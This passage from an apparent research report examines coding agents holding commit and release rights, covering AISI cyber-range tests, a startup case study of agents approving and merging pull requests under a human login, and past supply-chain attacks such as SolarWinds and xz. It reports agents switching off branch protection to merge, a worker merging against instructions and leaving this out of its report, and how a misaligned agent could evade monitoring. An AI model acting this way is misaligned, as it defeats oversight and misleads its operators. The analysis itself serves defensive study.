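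The tests may make harm look harder than it would be in ordinary use, because the agents had no rights over the projects they attacked and had to deceive a maintainer or publish under a new name. They did have an open internet connection, whereas many coding agents have a restricted network but can write to the repository. A filter that looks for signs of hacking has less to detect when an agent pushes a harmful change using access its operator gave it. Neither AISI's tests nor Anthropic's study measured how often an agent would misuse such access.

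The results also bear on how long the other limits will hold. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test, reported by AISI in December 2026, in which AISI asked models to attack a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, a configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended, and the models' safeguards were off.

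That test didn't measure whether either model would attack a network without being asked. But a sandbox can restrain an agent regardless of its intentions only if the agent can't break out, and AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring could both become less reliable as models improve. A capable enough agent might also use an exploit to obtain credentials its operator withheld.

Since July, AISI has begun requiring staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action during a run. It advises other evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

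## Records of who acted when agents use human accounts

AISI and Anthropic could tell which model took each harmful action in their tests because they ran the agents and had the transcripts. A company that finds a harmful change in its own software often has less evidence. It can look up which account made the change, but if an agent was using a developer's login, the code host records the change under the developer's name.

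### Why an approval counts as a second person

When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the revision, the state of the review (such as approved or dismissed) and the time. Many organisations use these records to show separation of duties, meaning that nobody can both write a change and approve it for production. The check compares accounts, so two accounts count as two people.

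Auditors may rely on the same records. SOC 2 is a type of audit that companies use to show customers how they protect data. Under its criterion CC8.1, companies should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?* that the criterion does not require review by a second person, but a company can offer approvals from people who did not write the change as evidence. An auditor can then pick any change and ask who approved it and whether the tests had passed first.

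Suppose two developers maintain the online shop's pricing code, and each lets an agent use their login. The agents stay within the access they were given: one writes a change and opens a pull request, and the other approves and merges it. GitHub records one developer as the author and the other as the approver, so branch protection lets the change through even if neither developer has looked at it.

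### The Bashi AI study

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software and is preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through one personal GitHub account that could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals through this account, and another ran the merges. The firm's two engineers also used agents under their own accounts, and no agent had its own GitHub identity.

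The study covers all 786 pull requests that the firm merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji links 657 (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 had an explicit label, and the rest came from the lead's account, which agents nearly always operated. To find out who had acted, Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that approved or merged a pull request, and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

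Manji also used GitHub's records to check whether each merge had met the firm's two main conditions. Before the merge, an account other than the author's had to approve the pull request's final commit, and the required test had to start and pass on that commit. Dismissed approvals did not count. The results exclude 63 pull requests from a bot that updates software dependencies.

| Period and destination | Merges | Met both conditions | Main reason for failures |
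|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 | Administrators could merge without approval |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | Agents had switched protection off |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 | None |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 | Some branches had no protection |

All 263 merges into main in the enforced period passed. Of these, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent session had submitted through the technical lead's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried an agent's label. GitHub recorded all the agent-submitted approvals as ordinary approvals by the lead, and 43 of the 71 changes had reached production by the end of the study.

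The 71 merges are those for which nobody can now establish who decided. Manji decided some of them and let a session pass the decision on, but left others to the session's judgement and kept no record of which were which.

The other 192 may not all have had a careful human review either. One engineer reported that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review before the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. Manji could not check who had submitted the engineers' approvals without transcripts from their machines, which were not available for the study.

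Even when a person clearly made a decision, its conditions can be ignored. Just after the study period, this engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise be taken as valid. GitHub counted both as full approvals, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix.

The evidence comes from one firm with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Outsiders can't check the matches because the transcripts are confidential, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% therefore can't be generalized to other companies. The gap in GitHub's records is a firmer finding, because it would exist at any company whose agents submit approvals through people's accounts.

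### Agents that changed the rules they worked under

Agents at Bashi AI also switched branch protection off. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it again and, with its workers, merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, scripts removed the rule for administrators before individual merges and restored it immediately afterwards.

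During the transition period, 17 merges broke the firm's rule in this way. Thirteen received an approval afterwards, and four never did. Manji describes them as deliberate exceptions, all but one under a recorded emergency change for security work, so they don't show that the agents defied anyone. But they show that the same login let an agent both approve a change and suspend the approval rule. A misaligned agent with that login could suspend the rule for ten seconds, and anyone who checked the settings later would find nothing wrong.

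In another incident, on 19 August, a worker agent went against its instructions to do research and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, because the worker's report had not mentioned it. Manji's sessions later turned such corrections into written rules for future agents, but of 45 rules, only three had a technical mechanism behind them, seven had a partial one, and 35 were only text.

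On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into one another's branches in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approvals applied to earlier revisions and the tests had not started. The merges broke no rule, because protection covered only the main and production branches, and the combined change was approved and tested again before it reached main. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead, who typed none of the commands.

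### What studies of public repositories can see

Larger studies usually have to infer who acted from account names. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) analysed 29,585 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, involving five AI coding tools. Automated accounts merged only 54 of them, or 0.24% of those merged. A person had reviewed 33 of the 54 before the merge. Chung and Hassan treat the other 21 as an upper limit on merges that an agent might have authorised by itself, because a team could also have set up an automatic merge.

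That limit holds only if agents use recognisable accounts. The study counted an account as human unless GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". Any approvals or merges that agents made through an ordinary developer's login would count as human. The true number could be higher than 21, but these records cannot show by how much.

A recorded review is also weak evidence of how closely anyone read the code. Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in their data. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in the same public dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did happen. When people took part, they were often steering an agent instead of giving their own assessment.

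Independent human review often seems to be limited to the riskiest changes. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% relied on another developer to review agent-written code more generally. Of those who answered a separate question, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. These are self-reports and may overstate how careful the developers are.

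### Labels on commits

Many agents identify themselves in commits. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the most common way is a line at the end of the commit message that names the agent as co-author, with the developer as the main author. Less often, the agent is listed as the main author. Some agents add a different line, such as a note that the agent generated the change.

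Counts that use only one kind of label miss most of the activity. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025 in a collection of more than 180 million repositories. A search for Claude's own account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others could be identified only by a line in the commit message. The total is a minimum because the search could not find unlabeled commits.

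Labels can also disappear when a team merges a pull request. Many teams use a squash merge, which combines all the pull request's commits into one new commit. A separate dataset lists 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with the Codex label. They attribute the gap to squash merges that erased the label.

Users can change or remove the labels that agents add to commits. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its label with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its label off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Labelled commits could therefore drop because a vendor changed a setting, even if developers used agents just as much.

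When a commit is unlabelled, an investigator has only its contents to show whether an agent wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without labels, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. On the full test set, their best detector missed about half of the agents' commits, and only about a third of the commits it flagged were from agents. The main clue was the length of the commit message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people in the same repositories. When the researchers compared commits of similar size, their detectors did little better than chance at recognising Claude Code.

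Such a detector can help someone decide which commits to examine first, but it can't establish who wrote a particular one. An agent could pass as a person by writing shorter messages. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better result, 97.2% on a measure that combines precision and recall, but for an easier task. All the pull requests in its test came from agents, and the classifier had to identify which of five agents had submitted each one.

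### Signatures and separate accounts

Commit signing gives stronger evidence than a line of text. The author signs the commit with a private key, and anyone can check that the signature matches and that nobody has altered the commit since. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced in April that the agent signs every commit it makes. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. Since March, each commit message has also linked to the logs of the session that produced it (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

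This works well because Copilot's cloud agent has its own identity. An agent on a developer's laptop may be able to sign with the developer's key, which would make it look as if the developer wrote the commit. A signature also does not show who decided to accept the change.

Teams can give their own agents separate accounts, and Manji cites a project that did so in October 2026 after finding the same problem. But a separate account doesn't by itself prevent an agent from supplying a required approval. On GitHub, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it review them, so a team also needs a rule about whose approvals count.

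### Rules on who may approve

One such rule uses a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for each part of a repository. A team can list only humans in this file and require one of them to approve every change. Agents can still comment and review, but their approvals do not count. Manji recommended this arrangement but had not tested it.

It would have blocked the 71 merges only if Bashi AI had also kept the lead's login away from the agents. Otherwise, a session could have approved them as the lead, who would presumably be a code owner. With both measures, a person would have had to submit those 71 approvals, or about five a day. That is manageable, but a busy lead might start to approve them by habit, as many users do with permission prompts.

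Two other GitHub rules offer less protection when agents use human accounts. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a rule that stops people approving work they requested from Copilot. It applies only to pull requests that GitHub identifies as Copilot's, so it would not have affected the ones that agents at Bashi AI opened through people's accounts. The second rule requires approval of the last push from someone other than the person who made it. This rule compares accounts, so agents using two developers' logins could satisfy it. Manji did not test whether it would have stopped any of the 71 merges.

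GitHub also lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the number required for a pull request (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Its records are more accurate than Bashi AI's because they list Copilot as the approver. But if a team requires only one approval, an agent could write a change under a developer's login and Copilot could approve it without a second person being involved. A team might reasonably allow this for documentation but not for workflow files and permissions.

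### Records an agent cannot write

A team could also ask its agents to note who made each decision. Manji argues that a record the agent can write is not independent evidence. An agent that misunderstood its instructions would record the wrong decision, and a misaligned agent could invent one. The decision has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as an account that no agent can log in to.

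Agents helped to write Bashi AI's change log, which on 1 October listed four merges as having passed their tests when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge. The error came from a script that read GitHub's combined status instead of the result of the required test. Someone who relied on the log would have found no problem.

GitHub's records are harder for an agent to change. Manji's recomputation used them to find merges that went through while protection was off, with only about a thousand read-only requests. A team could run the same check on a schedule. But Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not give programs access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history of the protection settings from the change log and the agents' transcripts.

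An audit log should have given a more reliable history of those changes, but it would still have recorded them under the lead's account, whether a person or an agent made them. To distinguish the two, a team needs both the log and separate identities for people and agents.

During the study, Bashi AI had only one of the eight recommendations on Manji's checklist in place, which was to have merge scripts read the result of the required test itself. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using the lead's account. Manji plans to give the agents their own identity and apply some of the other measures before the audit, and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals to the auditor.

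### What lost attribution costs an investigator

Suppose the online shop discovers that its pricing code has been sending customer records to a stranger. The change came from a developer's account that several agents also used. The developer may have written it, an agent may have made a mistake or followed a prompt injection, someone may have stolen the login, or a misaligned agent may have done it deliberately. The shop's response depends on which of these happened. If the login was stolen, the shop needs to replace it. If an agent followed a prompt injection, the shop needs to find the injected text and every other agent that read it. If the model is misaligned, other teams that use it may have the same problem.

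The table, based on Manji's comparison of the sources, shows how much an investigator could learn about a change approved and merged through the lead's account at Bashi AI.

| Question | GitHub's records | Saved transcripts | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the change? | The account that opened the pull request | Usually the command that opened it | How much an agent wrote |
| Who reviewed it? | The account and the revision | The agent's own review | What any person read |
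| Who decided to accept it? | No record | No record | Whether the lead or an agent decided |
| Who merged it? | The account and the time | Usually the session or script | Who told it to merge |

A shared login also makes the damage harder to contain. The lead's account had opened 487 of the 723 pull requests that did not come from the bot, so an investigator who distrusted that account would have to recheck all 487. Blocking the account would stop both the lead and nearly all of the lead's agents. If each agent had its own identity, the investigator could block one and check only its work.

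If records list agents' actions under people's names, nobody can use them to work out whether, across many incidents, agents cause more harm than people with similar permissions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, also found that reviewers looked for a clearly accountable person behind AI-written pull requests.

### What transcripts add, if someone keeps them

Agents can also leave better evidence than people do. A developer who edits code by hand may leave only a commit and a short message, while an agent's transcript can contain the commands it ran, the files it opened and the messages it received. For every approval that the lead's account gave to an engineer's pull request in the last three weeks of the study, Manji could identify the session it came from. For the seven merges on 14 October, the transcript contained the exact command, a level of detail that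 isn't recorded when a person clicks "approve" in a browser.

An investigator with good transcripts might learn more about an agent's change than about a person's. The transcript could show whether the agent read a malicious instruction just before it acted, which would help distinguish a prompt injection from a mistake. The transcript is weaker evidence of the agent's motive, as is the PocketOS agent's confession.

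Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had transcripts only for sessions from 14 September onwards. The transcript of the worker that merged pull requests against its instructions on 19 August was already gone, and the study had to rely on an incident report written that day. A transcript would have been most useful in this case, because it might have shown whether the worker misread its instructions or understood them and went ahead anyway.

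A team can copy transcripts to storage that its agents cannot change, and keep them for as long as it might need to investigate a release. An agent may be able to edit or delete transcripts that stay on the machine where it works. Transcripts can contain customer data and any passwords the agent read, and keeping them longer gives that information more time to leak, so the team also has to limit who can open the archive.

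## How far past supply-chain compromises spread, from SolarWinds to xz

After tracing a harmful release, an investigator has to find out who received it. Coding agents have caused too few bad releases to show how far one can spread, but attackers have caused several large ones since 2017. Attackers who controlled a release or an update system could send changes to the same users as an agent with release rights could.

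Reports of these attacks often mix up four counts. Suppose someone publishes a harmful version of the online shop's pricing package. The exposed count covers shops that use the package and could receive the new version. The installed count covers only shops that run that version. The contacted count covers shops where the harmful code exchanged messages with the attacker, who could then send it further orders. The harmed count covers shops that lost data, money or working systems. If the harmful code was a mistake, no attacker contacts any shop, but the code could still harm every shop that runs it.

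### SolarWinds

In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor known as SUNBURST in several updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their networks. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

Most of the dates below come from SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) and from Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers who answered a Senate committee's questions for the company.

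| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest access that investigators found |
| October 2019 | Attackers test whether they can add code to an Orion build |
| February 2020 | Attackers start adding SUNBURST to builds |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the affected updates |
| Late May 2020 | The US Justice Department notices odd traffic from an Orion server |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove their code from the build system |
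| November 2020 | The security company FireEye detects an intrusion in its own systems |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack |

Nobody has established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds. The investigators thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or logins stolen through phishing or other means. They could not tell which it was because SolarWinds had too little data from that time.

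SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, explains that a tool called SUNSPOT added the backdoor to Orion on the build system, while it was compiling clean source code. The attackers did not change the source repository, so a reviewer could have read every commit without finding the backdoor. An agent that runs inside the build job might have had this kind of access, but one that can only write to a repository would not.

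Outside testing would probably not have caught the backdoor either. Merrigan and Phillips say that SolarWinds had not submitted the affected versions for a security certification it used for government sales, and that the certification's tests were not deep enough to find the backdoor.

SolarWinds responded by building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. If an attacker or agent with rights in only one environment altered the build there, the results would not match. The comparison would not catch a harmful line in the source code, because all three builds would include it.

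SolarWinds published its first figures in its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, two days after it learned of the attack. It had more than 300,000 customers and had warned roughly 33,000 who had active maintenance contracts for Orion. It believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version.

SolarWinds later explained that the figure of 18,000 came from download records, though some news reports had wrongly treated it as the number of organisations hacked. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach the attackers. SolarWinds then examined a sample of DNS data, which records the internet names that computers look up, and estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers.

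The White House's count was similar to SolarWinds's, even though the company had an obvious interest in a low number. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reports that the attackers got into at least nine agencies and about 100 private companies. This total may be slightly higher than the company's because it covers the whole campaign. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists Orion as only one of the attackers' ways in.

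The SolarWinds attackers followed up on well under 1% of the customers who might have installed the compromised update. This was mostly their choice. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* says that they selected a small group of valuable targets, mainly for espionage, and each extra victim would have made discovery more likely. According to HSToday, Anne Neuberger, then the top White House cybersecurity official, said that "the scale of potential access far exceeded the number of known compromises".

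The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack* quotes a later government estimate that the attackers could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems. The number of customers who installed the update is therefore a better guide than the number harmed to how much damage someone who controls a release can do. An update that deleted data, or a mistake that crashed the program, would have affected more than 100 customers.

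### xz

xz is a compression library that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby when someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how this person gained control of the project.

Jia Tan's first patch, sent in October 2021, was harmless. In the spring of 2022, two other accounts complained about slow progress, and by June they were pressing Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and little time. The timeline concludes that the accounts were probably fakes, created to push him into giving Jia Tan more control. By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could merge changes directly, a right that an operator can give an agent in minutes. Jia Tan built their first release in March 2023.

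In March 2023, the new maintainer, Jia Tan, also began receiving the xz bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. In July, Jia Tan turned off a feature in those tests that the backdoor would later use. Each change had a plausible technical reason, and according to the timeline, turning off the feature may have been innocent.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added files to the xz repository that looked like ordinary test data but contained hidden code. Version 5.6.0 followed a day later. Its release archive included a script that inserted the hidden code when someone built xz as a Linux package. The script was not in the repository, so a reviewer who looked only there would have missed it. Jia Tan used commit rights to add the files and release rights to distribute the script.

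The backdoor targeted SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The standard version of SSH does not use xz, but Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions modify it in a way that indirectly loads the xz library. On those systems, the attacker could have run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor while looking into a performance problem. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to xz. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, 34 days after the release of version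 5.6.0.

By then, the release had reached these distributions:

| Distribution | Took a backdoored release? | Effect on SSH |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | Yes, two days after release | Exposed |
| Debian testing | Yes, ten days after release | Exposed |
| Debian stable | No | None |
| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | Yes | Potentially exposed |
| Gentoo and Arch | Yes | None known, because they do not modify SSH in this way |
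| Ubuntu | Jia Tan asked it to on 28 March | None known in its finished releases |

Linux Compatible also lists an update from Kali, a distribution for security testing. Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, says the attack affected only "a very limited set of worldwide systems" and that it found no further tampering on them. No count of the installations is available, and nobody has reported that the attacker used the backdoor.

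The Linux distributions' slow release process limited the spread of the xz backdoor. Debian gives new versions first to people who have chosen to test them, and most Debian servers run the stable version, which changes much later. The backdoor might also have stopped working in future versions, because developers of another Linux component had already merged a change that would stop that component from loading xz. Unlike Debian, the npm and PyPI registries make a new version available to everyone at once, so any waiting period depends on users' own settings.

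Of the cases in this section, xz is the most similar to giving an agent access deliberately. Collin gave Jia Tan the rights, although only after a long deception, so Jia Tan could publish the malicious releases without exploiting a flaw in the project's systems. The case also shows why it matters whether an agent that can release software builds releases from the repository alone. The malicious releases contained an extra script that was not in the Git repository, and Arch began building xz from that repository after the attack.

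### NotPetya, Kaseya and four other cases

Attackers who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom harmed a larger share of the computers they reached. In June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, to spread destructive malware called NotPetya. The US government attributed it to Russia's military intelligence services, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. NotPetya used Windows flaws and stolen passwords to move through company networks, so it also wiped computers that had never run M.E.Doc. The number of computers harmed can therefore be higher than the number that installed the update.

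Kaseya makes VSA, a program that IT service firms use to manage their clients' computers. In July 2021, a ransomware group exploited flaws in VSA servers that the firms ran themselves. The group used the servers' normal ability to install software on clients' machines, without changing Kaseya's releases. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses that those firms served. An agent with administrator rights on such a server could have reached the same clients without an exploit.

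The attack on 3CX, which makes a business phone app, began when an employee installed a tampered copy of another company's trading program, X_TRADER, on a personal computer. The attackers used the access this gave them to reach 3CX's build systems, and in March 2023 the company unknowingly released a malicious version of its app. In a similar chain, attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy.

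Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. In January 2021, attackers changed a script that customers' pipelines downloaded on every run, and used it to collect pipeline secrets. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* says a user warned Codecov in April after the script failed a checksum test, which compares a file's fingerprint with the published one. Customers who ran the script without this test were not alerted to the change in this way.

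tj-actions, a set of ready-made steps for GitHub pipelines, included one that more than 23,000 repositories used. In March 2025, an attacker with a stolen token changed its version tags to point to code that printed secrets in job logs. The security company Endor Labs examined 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. It found that 614 had run it while the malicious code was in place, and that 218 of these had leaked secrets. These counts are unusually clear because public job logs showed both the runs and the leaks.

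In September 2025, the npm worm Shai-Hulud spread to more than 500 packages without the attackers choosing each target. It stole publishing tokens from developers' machines and used them to release infected versions of those developers' packages. A second version followed in November, and GitGuardian later counted the machines it infected and the working secrets on them.

The table measures time to discovery from the first harmful release or update.

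| Case | Entry route | Time to discovery | Exposed | Installed | Contacted | Harmed | How found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | M.E.Doc's update system | About ten weeks | About a million computers with M.E.Doc | Not known | Not known | Companies in dozens of countries; about $10 billion in estimated damage | Computers stopped working |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unknown first entry, then the build system | About nine months | About 33,000 Orion customers | Fewer than 18,000 | Fewer than 100, by SolarWinds' estimate | Nine agencies and about 100 companies in the wider campaign | FireEye investigated its own breach |
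| Codecov, 2021 | Credential left in a Docker image | Two months | Up to about 29,000 customers | Not known | Not known | Reportedly hundreds of customers | A checksum did not match |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Flaws in VSA servers | Hours | 800,000 to a million client businesses | Up to 1,500 | Fewer than 60 service firms | Up to 1,500 client businesses | Ransomware locked files |
| 3CX, 2023 | An employee's computer, through X_TRADER | A few weeks | About 600,000 companies | Not known | Follow-up malware seen on fewer than ten machines | Not known | Security software flagged the app |
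| xz, 2024 | Rights earned as a maintainer | Five weeks | Future users of the affected distributions | Mostly pre-release systems | None known | None known | Freund investigated slow logins |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Stolen token | About a day | More than 23,000 repositories | 614 of the 5,416 examined | Not needed, because secrets appeared in logs | 218 leaked secrets | A monitoring tool noticed unusual network traffic |
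| npm worm, 2025 | Stolen publishing tokens | About a day in the first wave | Users of more than 500 packages | 6,943 machines counted in the second wave | Malware uploaded the secrets it found | At least 3,760 working secrets in the second wave | Developers and security companies noticed strange releases |

Some figures, especially those for exposure, are the companies' own estimates or rough totals from news reports. The units also differ between rows, such as computers, customers and repositories, so the totals are not directly comparable.

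People usually discovered attacks that did visible damage soon after the damage began, as they did when agents deleted databases. A misaligned agent that hid a fault for later use would be more like the SolarWinds attackers, who removed their code from the build system six months before SolarWinds learned of the attack. Removing the code from the build system did not remove the compromised update already on customers' servers.

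### Which repositories are chokepoints

Few repositories have this kind of reach. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) modelled how better or worse maintenance of one Python package would affect the packages that rely on it. They studied 718,750 packages on PyPI and more than two million dependencies, and found that 0.1% of the packages, or roughly 720, accounted for about 80% of the total effect.

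The study does not model malicious code, so the packages that would spread an attack furthest may differ somewhat. The ranking also depends on the measure. Tsakpinis and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation (0.31) between a package's downloads and its structural importance, which depends on how many other packages rely on it and how important those are. A team that checks only downloads could underestimate its package's reach.

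A project's size is also a poor guide to how far a compromise could spread. *Hidden Amplifiers* (2026) gives the example of ms, a JavaScript package with five methods and 829,914 dependents. An agent making a small edit to ms could affect far more software than one rewriting a large company's internal tools.

But not all 829,914 dependents of ms would install a new version. Some projects have pinned an older version, and others may no longer have any users. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulates attacks on a network of about 1.57 million npm packages. It follows only dependencies that accept newer versions automatically, and gives more weight to packages with more downloads. This method comes closer to counting actual installs than a simple list of dependents does.

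Zimmermann and colleagues, cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), found that someone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) found that npm projects installed 83.7 packages on average and as many as 785, while Python projects installed 10.2 on average and at most 57. An npm project therefore usually gives more outside maintainers, and any agents with their release rights, a way to change its code than a Python project does.

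*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025) mapped 1.3 million items in Java's main package repository and identified a similar group of hub libraries, on which much of the rest depends.

These studies would still have missed most of the chokepoints in the table. Orion, M.E.Doc, VSA and the 3CX app were commercial products, and Codecov's script and tj-actions ran in pipelines, so none would appear as an important node in a map of npm or PyPI packages. xz would also be hard to spot, because SSH depended on it only through changes that some Linux distributions had made. The npm worm is the only one of the eight that spread mainly through the kind of package network these studies measure.

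A repository is therefore most clearly a chokepoint if many outside systems automatically run what it releases, as with a popular package, a shared pipeline action or a widely used update program. A compromise is more dangerous if those systems hold powerful credentials, as pipelines often do, or if the software runs with administrator rights. A repository that controls a hosted service is also a chokepoint if many companies depend on that service, even if nobody installs anything from it.

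Most repositories are not chokepoints. An agent with full rights over a company's internal holiday calendar could cause trouble for the company's staff, but would have no direct way to change other companies' software. The same is true of most small packages. The online shop's pricing package would be a chokepoint only if enough other shops installed it.

Shai-Hulud is an exception to this division. It could start from a package with few users, steal a token there and use it to publish more packages. So a repository with little reach can still lead to a chokepoint if a developer or pipeline that uses it holds the right credentials.

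### Compromises that nobody found

The table includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and several went unrecognised for months. Schneier reports in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* that the Justice Department detected the SolarWinds intruders in late May 2020, because a server with a trial copy of Orion was sending unusual traffic, but did not understand what it had found. SolarWinds, a customer and two security companies had also investigated suspicious activity without finding the cause. A second customer report in November did not reveal the backdoor either.

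The available evidence can also make an attack look shorter or smaller than it was. SolarWinds' January 2021 timeline began in September 2019. Investigators later found that the attackers had access from January 2019, and could not rule out an earlier start. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quote GAO's finding that six agencies had too little data to determine what had happened on their networks during the two attacks GAO reviewed. According to SC Media, the government still could not confirm that the intruders had gone.

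Package registries' records do not always reveal a harmful release. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) tested a rule that compares each new version with earlier ones in the same series. The rule accepted one of the malicious versions because it came from the same account as the genuine version before it. An agent that misused its own release rights would be just as hard to detect this way.

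The known compromises probably spread further than a typical one and ended sooner than quiet ones do. A release that locks files on a thousand companies' computers is hard to miss, but a backdoor used against two companies may never be found.

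## Whether commit and release rights remove the costliest step of an attack

Someone who can release widely used software can reach thousands of organisations. Most attackers first have to obtain release rights, but an operator may give them to a coding agent on its first day. How much easier this makes a serious attack depends on how hard the other steps are.

### Six stages and how long they took

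A supply-chain attack has roughly six stages:

1. Gaining rights over the code, the build or the release.
2. Inserting a change, which includes writing the harmful code.
3. Passing review and build.
4. Distribution, or getting users to install the new version.
5. Staying undetected for as long as the attack needs.
6. Using the access downstream, for example to steal data.

The table shows how much of the elapsed time each stage took in the xz and SolarWinds attacks. The xz count covers 881 days, from Jia Tan's first patch to Freund's private warning. The SolarWinds count is in calendar months, because investigators could date some events only to the month, and covers the period from the earliest known access in January 2019 to December 2020.

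| Stage | xz | Share | SolarWinds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining rights | 505 days, to Jia Tan's first release | 57% | At most 9 months, to the first test | 39% |
| Preparing and inserting the change | 342 days | 39% | 4 months | 17% |
| Review and build | 1 day | 0.1% | 1 month | 4% |
| Distribution | 33 days, until discovery | 4% | 3 months | 13% |
| Further use before discovery | None known | 0% | 6 months | 26% |

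The table has no separate row for staying undetected because the attackers had to do it throughout. The SolarWinds attackers may also have started using their access while the updates were still going out.

Gaining trust was the longest stage of the xz attack. Jia Tan needed 427 days to get the right to merge changes and another 78 days to publish a release. Review then took almost no time, partly because a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) notes.

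But Jia Tan held both rights for almost a year before adding the backdoor. They probably spent some of that time preparing. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, someone called Hans Jansen, who seems to have existed only for this project, sent patches in June 2023 that gave the backdoor a place to attach. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service they controlled. An agent with full rights from the start might still have needed months for such work. If Jia Tan was mainly waiting to look more trustworthy, however, building trust took up to 96% of the time.

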